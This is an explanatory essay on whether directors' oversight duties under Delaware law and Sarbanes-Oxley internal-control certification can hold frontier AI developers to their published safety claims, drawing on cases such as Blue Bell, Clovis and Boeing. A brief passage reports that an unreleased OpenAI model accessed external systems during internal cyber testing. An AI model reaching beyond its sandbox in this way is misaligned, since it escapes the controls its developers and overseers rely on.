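# Director oversight duties and internal-control certification as checks on AI developers' safety claims

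## What AI developers claim about safety, and who can hold them to it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish many safety claims, which are statements about a model's dangers, its safeguards, or the company's compliance with its own safety rules. Companies usually set out these rules in a safety framework, a published document explaining how they assess severe risks and decide what safeguards a model needs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with such frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of particular models under the framework.

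Two parts of US corporate law bear on whether anyone can hold a developer to such statements: the duty of directors to oversee their company's central risks, and the rules under which executives certify, and auditors examine, a company's internal controls. Judges developed the duty and Congress wrote the rules long before frontier AI models existed.

Outsiders can check very little for themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, so assessors can rarely tell the exact conditions of a company's test, whether the result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Some developers let assessors see more, but under one-off contracts whose terms are seldom public, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage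 and colleagues think more disclosure would not solve the problem on its own, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### Four kinds of claim

The evidence needed to expose a false safety claim depends on the kind of claim. Some claims are promises about what the company will do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes a fairly clear promise that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds the acceptable level, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". To show that OpenAI had broken this promise, a critic would have to show that it released a model while its own assessment put the remaining risk too high. Anyone can see the release, but the assessment is harder to check. OpenAI undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable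 conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. A critic would want to read that document first, but OpenAI holds it in its own files.

Such a promise is also weak because the company decides what "acceptable" means and can rewrite the rule. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was reworking its safety rules in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI also tightened access controls across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). The revision, as eWeek describes it, appears to make the rules stricter, but a company that can change its promises at will could also weaken them.

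In the same episode, OpenAI also reported a measurement, meaning what happened in a test, when it disclosed that the model had got out to external systems. Because this result is unflattering, outsiders have some reason to believe it, but they can't know whether OpenAI disclosed everything. More often a measurement is a score in a risk report, such as the one Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced for its Muse Spark model in April. The developer holds all the raw records that could refute a score: the logs, the prompts, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, and any runs the company left out. Outsiders can rerun some tests on the released product, but the company may have tested a different version. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, staff typically assess a version of the model before they add safety mitigations to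 it.

Accurate scores can also mislead. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may do more with better tools or prompting. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability.

This kind of claim is a judgement that goes beyond the test results. The typical example is "the risk is low", but a claim of high risk is also a judgement. In the August episode, for example, eWeek reported that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its older set of safety rules, requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches a Critical threshold while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

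Judgements are the hardest claims to prove false. OpenAI describes its decisions about thresholds as holistic, resting on all the available evidence, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out. Two honest experts could disagree about the same results. Neither a later disaster nor a quiet year would prove whether the judgement was reasonable when the company made it. The most damaging evidence would show what people knew, such as a memo in which the staff who signed off admitted to believing something else, or a bad result they had seen and left out. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model its risk threshold, so they would be the people to ask, but their emails and notes belong to the company.

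Developers also make statements of compliance, in which they say they followed their own safety frameworks. In a 2026 statement about Astra, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, OpenAI wrote that its framework had already guided it through earlier jumps in capability and that "We are applying the same principle here." This is much looser than saying that the company carried out each step its framework requires, and it is hard to see what evidence could contradict it. A specific statement of compliance would probably be the easiest safety claim to check, because the standard is public and an auditor would only need to establish whether people did what it prescribes. With access to the records, the auditor could determine whether an authorised person approved the release before it happened and whether anyone granted an exception, without judging how dangerous the model is.

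Those records are internal as well. Employees may know of a breach, and Meta says it is developing a protocol for reporting one, including anonymously. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The two officers also decide whether to approve models for deployment, so a complaint may concern the same people who have the power to act on it.

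| Kind of claim | Evidence that would show it false | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | An assessment that put the risk too high at the time of release | The developer; the release itself is public |
| Measurement | Test logs, conditions and omitted runs | The developer; outsiders can repeat some tests |
| Judgement | Signs that those responsible disbelieved it or hid contrary results | Executives and safety staff |
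| Statement of compliance | Missing or late approvals, undisclosed exceptions | The developer; employees may know |

### Directors, officers and shareholders

Much of the evidence is inside the company, so it matters who has authority over the company and who can take its leaders to court. In an American corporation, the board of directors holds ultimate authority and appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business. Shareholders own the stock and normally elect the board. The law of the state where the company is incorporated governs relations among these groups, wherever the company has its offices. Many large companies incorporate in Delaware.

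Directors owe the company two basic duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay reasonable attention when making decisions. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and in the company's interest instead of their own. The oversight duty, which obliges directors to try in good faith to monitor central risks, is part of loyalty. This classification matters because Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Such exemptions, which lawyers call exculpation, are very common. So if a board carelessly approves a flawed risk report and the charter has the usual clause, a shareholder cannot get damages from the directors without proving something worse than carelessness.

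Shareholders usually try to enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains that in such a suit, shareholders sue on behalf of the corporation, often over alleged misconduct by those who run it. The reasoning is that directors who breach their duties injure the company, so the claim belongs to the company, but a board can hardly be relied on to sue its own members. Any money recovered also goes to the company. Someone who has been harmed by an AI model but owns no stock cannot bring such a suit.

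Some states let companies restrict derivative suits further. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets a corporation set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, that shareholders must own before bringing one. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026), a holder of 100 Southwest Airlines shares complained to the airline's board in April 2025 about its decision to end free checked bags. The law took effect soon afterwards, and the board promptly amended its bylaws to require a 3% stake. In March 2026 a federal court in Texas dismissed the shareholder's suit for good.

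Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a less common type of for-profit company whose directors must weigh other interests alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares, the board must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. This balancing gives directors a lot of discretion. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, objected in 2025 that directors of a Delaware PBC have no duty to put the mission first unless the charter imposes one.

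Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the company's charter requires the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC) to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On paper, this is stricter than the three-way balance Anthropic describes. The public can't sue to enforce it, since under Delaware law only shareholders can enforce a PBC's balancing duty. But the Attorney General can hold OpenAI to the memorandum, and the parties agreed that a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over it.

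### Which law reaches which company

Six companies account for most of the safety claims that matter here, counting xAI as part of SpaceX, which acquired it in February 2026.

| Company | Legal form | State of incorporation | Listing status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under nonprofit control | Delaware | Private |
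| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware, as of early 2025 | Listed on Nasdaq |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington | Listed on Nasdaq |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary corporation | Texas | Public since June 2026 |

SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, a new record. OpenAI, which has moved more slowly, announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, adding that "it may be a while" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September it ruled out a 2026 listing (The National,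 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

The Delaware oversight duty applies to directors of both private and listed companies. It binds the directors of Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, and those of Meta if the company is still in Delaware. Babu, in *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware*, relayed a report in early 2025 that Meta was discussing a move. Fewer people might sue if a company is private. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at the close of its 2025 restructuring the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the rest. Many of those holders have reasons to stay on good terms with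 management. Microsoft's directors are subject to Washington State law, and courts there may look to Delaware's decisions but need not follow them.

An ordinary SpaceX investor has almost no way to bring an oversight suit. The company's bylaws use the full 3% ownership threshold, which Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* valued at roughly $37 billion of stock. It is nearly as hard for shareholders to sue on their own behalf. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes a broad ban on class actions, apparently in any forum, along with arbitration provisions and a jury trial waiver.

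The certification rules are federal law, so they apply regardless of the state in which a company is incorporated. They mainly cover companies with publicly traded securities. They apply to SpaceX as fully as to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and they now apply to Anthropic, though newly listed companies get a grace period for some requirements. They will not fully apply to OpenAI until it goes public. The oversight duty, by contrast, is hardest to enforce at SpaceX.

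Lawyers call the oversight duty the Caremark duty, after the Delaware case that established it. Shareholders enforce it after the fact by suing directors for ignoring a central risk. The certification rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals. They require signatures and audits on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Each tool can be judged on whether it would make a safety claim verifiable, so that someone outside management could test it against evidence, and whether it would make a false claim actionable, so that someone had standing to sue or to impose a penalty. A tool could meet one of these tests without meeting the other. For example, a researcher who owns no stock might rerun a published test and get a very different score, but have no one to sue under either tool. An OpenAI shareholder might be entitled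 to sue over a broken promise but never see the document that proves it was broken.

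## What the oversight duty requires of directors

Delaware's courts at first required little of directors. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders of a large equipment manufacturer sued its directors after employees had fixed prices with competitors. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that directors may trust their subordinates and have no duty to run a "system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing unless they have some reason for suspicion. This gave directors little reason to ask questions, since a board that never heard about a problem was not liable for it.

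William Allen, then the chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, took a stricter view in *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark International, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it paid doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued its board. The parties settled, so Allen only had to decide whether the terms were fair, and he thought the claim was weak. But he used the opinion to say that directors must conclude in good faith that the company's reporting system will bring them the right information in time. After that, not knowing about a problem was a weaker defence, because the board might be to blame for not knowing.

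The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, so the usual exculpation clause does not protect directors who breach it. The directors in *Stone* still won. As Chief Justice Leo Strine recounted in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), their bank had paid $50 million in fines after employees broke a law against money laundering, but the board had put considerable resources into compliance and relied on periodic reports about it.

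Under *Stone*, directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any system for reporting on the company's risks, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which includes ignoring a red flag it has revealed. In either case, shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. Allen called a claim for breach of this duty possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on, and judges have repeated the remark ever since.

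Three later cases show most of what the test requires in practice. In each, the judges were deciding whether to dismiss the suit before trial, so they assumed the shareholders' factual allegations were true. Much of the detail is still fairly reliable, because the shareholders had obtained the companies' own minutes and reports through books-and-records demands.

### Marchand and the missing reports

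Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its plants into its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three died. Blue Bell recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

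Blue Bell's management had plenty of warning. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into ice cream cartons at the Texas plant in 2009. In 2010 they found ten violations there, including another drip. Alabama's inspectors repeatedly ordered cleaning and repairs at the plant in their state. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, some on consecutive samples, which suggested that its efforts to eliminate it were failing.

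The directors met on 29 January 2014, days after an outside laboratory had twice reported signs of listeria at the Oklahoma plant, but the board's minutes don't mention the laboratory's findings. The April minutes record a brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from a Texas environmental regulator. In September an executive told the board that a recent sanitation audit had gone well. The complaint identified no other board discussion of food safety before the recall, so the directors had heard only favorable reports.

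The directors met again on 19 February 2015. Texas health officials had notified Blue Bell of positive tests six days earlier, but again nobody told the board. The company began a limited recall four days after the meeting. Even then, the directors left the response to management. In late March, after health authorities had connected Blue Bell's products with infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and the staff.

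The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, it paid outsiders to audit its plants, government inspectors visited regularly, and executives briefed the board on operations. The lower court concluded that controls existed and that Marchand was really complaining about how well they had worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that the manuals, audits and inspections showed at best that management was following standard legal requirements, which regulators don't usually direct at boards. They didn't show that the directors had any system for monitoring food safety themselves. The operational briefings weren't enough either, he wrote, because executives at any company will mention some operational matter at every board meeting, and if that satisfied the duty, it would be "a chimera".

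Strine stressed how much food safety mattered to a company with essentially one product. He called it "mission critical", a phrase lawyers now use for any risk that a board must monitor itself. The directors only had to try to monitor food safety, so he did not ask whether a better system would have caught the listeria. Blue Bell's directors could probably have satisfied him with a committee responsible for food safety, a regular slot on the board's agenda and a rule that managers pass on serious test results. The standard is low, but it forces a board to create a record that someone can later read.

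### Clovis and the overstated results

A board can also receive the information it needs and do nothing with it. Shareholders alleged this in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, which Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights decided in 2019. It is the closest precedent for a case about a misleading safety claim, because the company kept publishing a test result while its directors saw figures that undercut it.

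Clovis had no drugs on the market. Its best prospect was Roci, a lung cancer drug racing AstraZeneca's Tagrisso for a market worth an estimated $3 billion a year. Clovis ran Roci's trial under RECIST, a widely used set of rules for measuring whether tumours respond to a drug. The main measure was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Clovis included responses that a second scan had not confirmed, which, according to the shareholders, RECIST does not allow.

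| Date | What the company's own materials showed | What Clovis told the public |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2014 | Board: 58%, which management expected to change with patients' second and third scans | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | Board: 63%, against a confirmed 70% for Tagrisso; one slide labelled Roci's rate "Unconfirmed" | 67% |
| December 2014 to February 2015 | Board: a forecast of under 60% by mid-March, possibly under 50% | An annual report, signed by the directors, repeated the earlier figures |
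| April 2015 | Board: no group of patients above 53.3%, and some as low as 37.1% | 59%, in a medical journal |
| July 2015 | Management: a final rate of 42% | 60%, in a share prospectus signed by the whole board |
| October to November 2015 | Board: 46%, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed | 60%, until the correction |

On 16 November 2015 Clovis admitted that the confirmed rate was as low as 28 to 34%. Its shares fell 70%, losing more than $1 billion in value, and the company abandoned Roci the following spring.

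The shareholders could hardly argue that the board had no reporting system, because a committee was explicitly responsible for FDA compliance and the directors discussed the trial in detail at every meeting. Slights let the case go ahead on the other ground, that the directors had seen red flags and ignored them. Several directors had spent their careers in biotechnology or medicine, and one was a Harvard professor who had led clinical trials. Their expertise and thorough briefings counted against them, because Slights found it reasonable to infer that such people understood what "unconfirmed" meant and knew that the FDA would count only confirmed responses.

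The directors argued that the FDA had put Roci on a faster approval track, on which interim results didn't need confirmation, and that its guidance was less clear than the shareholders claimed. Slights accepted that they might prove this later. He also doubted whether the shareholders could show that the board's failure had caused the losses, since it "might well be that Roci simply did not work", in which case an honest board would only have disclosed the bad news sooner.

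The unusual legal status of the trial rules probably mattered a great deal. Slights distinguished ordinary business risk, where courts leave directors alone, from positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations, where courts expect more of them. Clovis had chosen RECIST voluntarily, but it then wrote RECIST into a trial protocol agreed with the FDA, which won't approve a drug if the company departs from its protocol. If Clovis had only promised its investors that it would follow RECIST, the oversight claim would have been much weaker.

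### Boeing and the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. Both times, software called MCAS forced the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane tended to tilt upwards, but it depended on a single sensor, and Boeing hadn't properly explained it to pilots or regulators. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let shareholders pursue the directors on both grounds, for having no reporting system for aircraft safety before the first crash and for ignoring a red flag after it.

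Before the 737 MAX crashes, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee covered risk in general, but it concentrated on production and finance and never raised the safety of the 737 MAX. When the board approved the plane in 2011, directors asked about schedules and contract penalties. According to three people who were there, nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe. Employees could report safety problems to an internal review body, but it had no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory warned a superior that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing plane, but the directors never heard about the warning.

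Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, took a week to write to the board about the Lion Air crash. His email assured the directors that the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. On 12 November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system. Muilenburg told the board that the article was false and blamed the Lion Air crew. The directors first met about the crash on 23 November, in an optional call with no minutes. At their December meeting they set aside five minutes for a legal memo on the crash and other matters. In late February they postponed any investigation of their own, and the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed two weeks later.

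The directors' best excuse is that Muilenburg reassured them, since boards are normally entitled to rely on what executives tell them. But by mid-November they also had a detailed press report that contradicted him about a system that might bring down another plane. Shortly after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal accident every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. The board did not consider grounding the plane until after the FAA had grounded it.

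In April 2019 the directors spent over two hours discussing the 737 MAX and set up a temporary committee to examine Boeing's safety processes. They created a permanent safety committee in August. Meanwhile, David Calhoun, the lead director, told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Based on the facts alleged, the Delaware Court of Chancery treated these statements as false. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had only a partial record.

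The two sides agreed to settle in October 2021, a month after the ruling. Zurn approved the terms in February 2022, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) records the deal and the objections to it. Boeing received $237.5 million, the largest recovery in a Delaware oversight case. Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX disaster had cost it more than $20 billion, so the settlement returned a little over 1% of the loss.

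The directors' insurers paid the entire settlement. Walter Ryan, a shareholder with about $6 million of Boeing stock, objected that no director had contributed anything. His lawyer argued that even a million dollars from Muilenburg, who by his account had left with $62 million, would have sent a different signal. The lead shareholders' lawyer replied, in effect, that this was impossible. The policies covered up to $550 million, far more than the most likely defendants could pay with their own money, and a deal that used the insurance would not also include payments from individuals. That is probably right as a matter of bargaining, but the most successful oversight case in Delaware's history still cost the directors nothing personally. The case also did not establish that they had done anything wrong. Zurn stressed that the 2021 ruling had found only a substantial likelihood of liability,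 and the directors denied any fault.

The lead lawyer also conceded that the claim about the years before the first crash would have been very hard to prove. The shareholders would have had to show that better oversight would have stopped Boeing from building the plane as it did. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger, because by then the directors had a specific warning and could have grounded the fleet.

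Boeing also agreed to governance changes. It had to add a director with expertise in aerospace engineering or product safety and keep at least three such directors on the board. Only independent directors could sit on the safety committee, and the chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the full board at least twice a year. Boeing had to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, and create an ombudsperson programme through which certain employees could confidentially raise concerns about its dealings with the FAA. That programme had to last five years and the other measures at least four. Nearly all of these measures improve what the board knows. They give the public much less information, mainly through a requirement that Boeing disclose the safety improvements it had made since the crashes.

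These measures were still in force in January 2024, when a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane over Portland, Oregon. Shareholders sued again. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court dismissed the case in August 2026, finding that the board had robust reporting and had used its business judgement about the risks. A working reporting system gives directors strong protection, even when the product fails again.

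### Officers

At Blue Bell and Boeing, managers had the most alarming information and did not pass it on to the board. Zurn dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unfit to bring it. It was also unclear then whether officers owed an oversight duty.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for most of their information, so officers must also try in good faith to gather information and report red flags upwards. An officer's duty normally covers only his or her own area, so a head of human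 resources would not usually be responsible for product flaws, but a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. As in claims against directors, shareholders must prove bad faith. Laster soon dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had taken steps to deal with the harassment.

After *McDonald's*, an executive who keeps a damaging test result from the board may be breaching their own duty. Leaving directors unaware of what managers know now gives both groups less protection from liability than it once did.

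### What courts look for in the records

In all three product cases, the judges relied heavily on minutes, board slides and committee charters, and asked much the same questions.

| What courts check | Blue Bell | Clovis | Boeing, before the second crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a committee have written responsibility for the risk? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the board discuss it on a regular schedule? | No | Yes, at every meeting | No |
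| Must managers report on it to the board? | No | The board received detailed trial data | No; monthly reports dealt with business results |
| Does bad news reach the directors, including complaints from staff? | No; they heard of one good audit | Yes, on slides with the caveats marked | Rarely; the internal safety body had no route to them |
| Do the minutes show what the board did once it knew? | It left the recall to management | It let the company keep publishing the figures | It postponed an investigation |

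Gaps in the records can be as damaging as their contents. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn concluded that if nothing in them helped the directors on a given point, it was reasonable to infer that no such evidence existed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) relays a law firm's advice that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders who ask for it.

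A board could follow that advice and satisfy most of the questions in the table without learning very much, by adding a safety item to each agenda, collecting a slide deck and minuting a short discussion. *Clovis* offers some protection against this, because a director who receives a revealing slide can't easily claim to have missed it, but only if the slides are honest. None of the questions in the table tests whether the company's underlying safety assessment was any good.

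### How far the duty should reach

Scholars disagree about whether the courts should build on these cases. Elizabeth Pollman argues in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) that the duty's public purpose is to stop companies from treating lawbreaking as another way to make money. On this view, it makes sense for courts to be strict about legal violations and lenient about bad investments, and the duty can matter even if directors almost never pay damages.

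Jennifer Arlen defends the newer rulings in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (2023) with an argument about incentives. Directors may prefer not to know about profitable misconduct, because once they know, they have to act. If they have a duty to seek out information about the most important legal risks, they can no longer safely avoid asking. The Boeing board's decision to delay its investigation fits this account well.

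In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), Roy Shapira argues that oversight suits became a serious threat largely because courts gave shareholders better access to internal records before suing. He welcomes the change partly because the suits reveal how boards handled a disaster, which other companies can learn from. Without *Marchand* and *Boeing*, for example, outsiders would know far less about what the two boards had heard.

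Stephen Bainbridge is the best-known opponent of the oversight duty. In *Caremark and Enterprise Risk Management* (2009), he pointed out that a company can't separate taking risks from managing them, so a court that reviews how directors managed a risk will end up second-guessing their decision to take it. Judges do this after the risk has gone wrong, and directors who fear being second-guessed may become too cautious. His later article, *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* (2022), opposes extending the duty to environmental and social matters. Its title suggests that he also considers the original doctrine a mistake.

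The courts have accepted part of Bainbridge's argument. Slights quoted an earlier ruling that making directors liable for "wrong" business decisions would cripple their ability to earn returns by taking risks. Even Strine, who did much to revive the duty, acknowledged that it may demand less than some commentators would like. Bainbridge's objection is harder to sustain against the facts of *Marchand*, where the board had made no decision about food safety for a court to second-guess.

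It is harder to say whether the duty covers a grave danger that no law addresses. Strine described the duty as covering a company's operations and finances as well as its legal compliance, which seems to include such a danger. But the FDA regulated Blue Bell and Clovis, the FAA regulated Boeing, and the plaintiffs in all three suits could point to binding rules. Pollman's reasoning gives courts little ground for extending the duty beyond such rules. Arlen's concern about wilful ignorance would apply equally to an unregulated hazard, though her argument too is about breaches of the law.

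## How oversight suits are fought, and why most fail

An oversight suit against a Delaware company usually starts with a letter requesting company records. Section 220 of the state's corporation statute gives shareholders a right to inspect certain records, and their lawyers use it before suing because the complaint will need details that only the company has. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must offer some credible basis for suspecting it, such as a press report or a regulator's findings. If the company refuses, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

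Outsiders learn almost nothing from this first step. They learn more if the suit goes further, but few suits get past the stage in the third row of this table.

| Stage | What outsiders can read | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Books-and-records demand | Nothing, unless the dispute goes to court | The letter and the records the company hands over |
| Complaint | The allegations, often with quotations from the records | Passages under seal, and all the records the lawyers didn't quote |
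| Motion to dismiss | The judge's opinion, which may describe minutes and board slides in detail | Whatever neither side put before the judge |
| Discovery | Very little, until a document turns up in a public filing | Internal emails and sworn interviews, usually under a court order |
| Trial | Testimony and exhibits in open court | Evidence that neither side uses |
| Settlement | The terms and any objections to them | Everything a full trial would have brought out |

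Under the current statute, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a company may restrict how shareholders use or share the records it hands over, and may black out passages unrelated to the shareholder's stated purpose. A researcher who suspects a safety claim is false therefore can't simply buy a share, collect the board's papers and publish them. The company may also insist that everything it produces counts as part of any later complaint, which stops a lawyer from quoting one alarming sentence and leaving out the reassuring page that followed.

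### Asking the board first

Because a derivative claim belongs to the company, the board ordinarily decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder who wants to pursue the claim instead must either ask the board to sue, which lawyers call making a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Courts usually respect a board's refusal, so shareholders in oversight cases nearly always argue futility.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge asks whether each director in office when the suit begins gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone in either position. Any one of these disqualifies a director, and the shareholder must disqualify at least half the board. Shareholders who sued the software company SolarWinds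 over a cyberattack had to disqualify six of its eleven directors.

Directors rarely profit personally from neglecting a safety problem, so most oversight suits depend on the question about liability. To show that the directors can't judge the claim fairly, shareholders have to show that the claim is strong before they can question any witnesses. The judge takes their specific allegations as true, but "describing the calamity and alleging that it occurred on the directors' watch" isn't enough, according to an earlier ruling that the SolarWinds judge quoted.

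Many suits fail here because the facts suggest that the company was badly run, but not that its directors acted in bad faith. Shareholders of the pharmacy chain Walgreens alleged that its billing practices for insulin had led to unnecessary refill reminders and had overcharged insurers and other payers. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed their suit in February 2024 because they hadn't alleged facts suggesting bad faith by the board, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Derivative Claim For Breach Of Duty* (2024).

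### The NiSource explosions

The suit over a gas disaster in Massachusetts rested on stronger facts, but it still failed. In September 2018, a crew working for a subsidiary of the energy company NiSource disconnected an old cast-iron pipe in Lawrence without first moving the sensing lines that reported its pressure. The control equipment detected a drop in pressure and sent high-pressure gas into a low-pressure network. The fires and explosions killed one person, injured 22 and damaged 131 structures.

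NiSource's subsidiaries had repeatedly broken pipeline safety laws, including record-keeping rules. At the Massachusetts subsidiary, six groups of staff in four locations kept the documents showing where the sensing lines ran, and some of the documents were wrong. A Detroit pension fund obtained NiSource's records and argued that the board had no system for monitoring pipeline safety, had tolerated lawbreaking as a way of doing business, and had ignored red flags.

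In *City of Detroit Police & Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick rejected all three arguments. The first failed because the fund's own documents showed that a safety committee had met five times a year since 2016, heard from senior executives at every meeting, and regularly briefed the full board. The second failed because the board's committees had taken concrete steps to bring the company into line with the rules. She thought the third, about red flags, had "more heft", but found the earlier violations too general, or too remote from the cause of the explosions, to have put the directors on notice of what was coming.

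A board can know that its company keeps breaking safety rules and still escape liability if the violations it heard about didn't point to the eventual accident. This test for red flags reasonably protects directors from being judged in hindsight, but it is quite demanding, because a plaintiff will seldom find a warning that closely describes the coming disaster.

The case revealed less new information than its length suggests. McCormick took much of her account of the accident from a report that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, had already published. The suit mainly added information about what NiSource's directors had heard and when. The dismissal also did not show that the pipelines had been safe, since McCormick only had to decide whether the directors were likely to be liable for bad faith.

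### SolarWinds and business risk

The SolarWinds board had done much less. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's main product, and customers installed the code with routine updates. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value.

According to the complaint, a board committee heard one briefing on cybersecurity, in February 2019. A slide listed a further discussion for January 2020, but nobody scheduled it. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity between October 2018, when the company went public, and December 2020, when it discovered the attack. During that period, an outsider warned the technology staff that the company was using the password "solarwinds123".

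Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). He agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company whose customers gave it access to their systems. But two board committees were responsible for it and one had heard a briefing, which he counted as at least a minimal reporting system. The directors never heard about the password, and the briefing wasn't a red flag because it described a general danger and said the company had coped so far.

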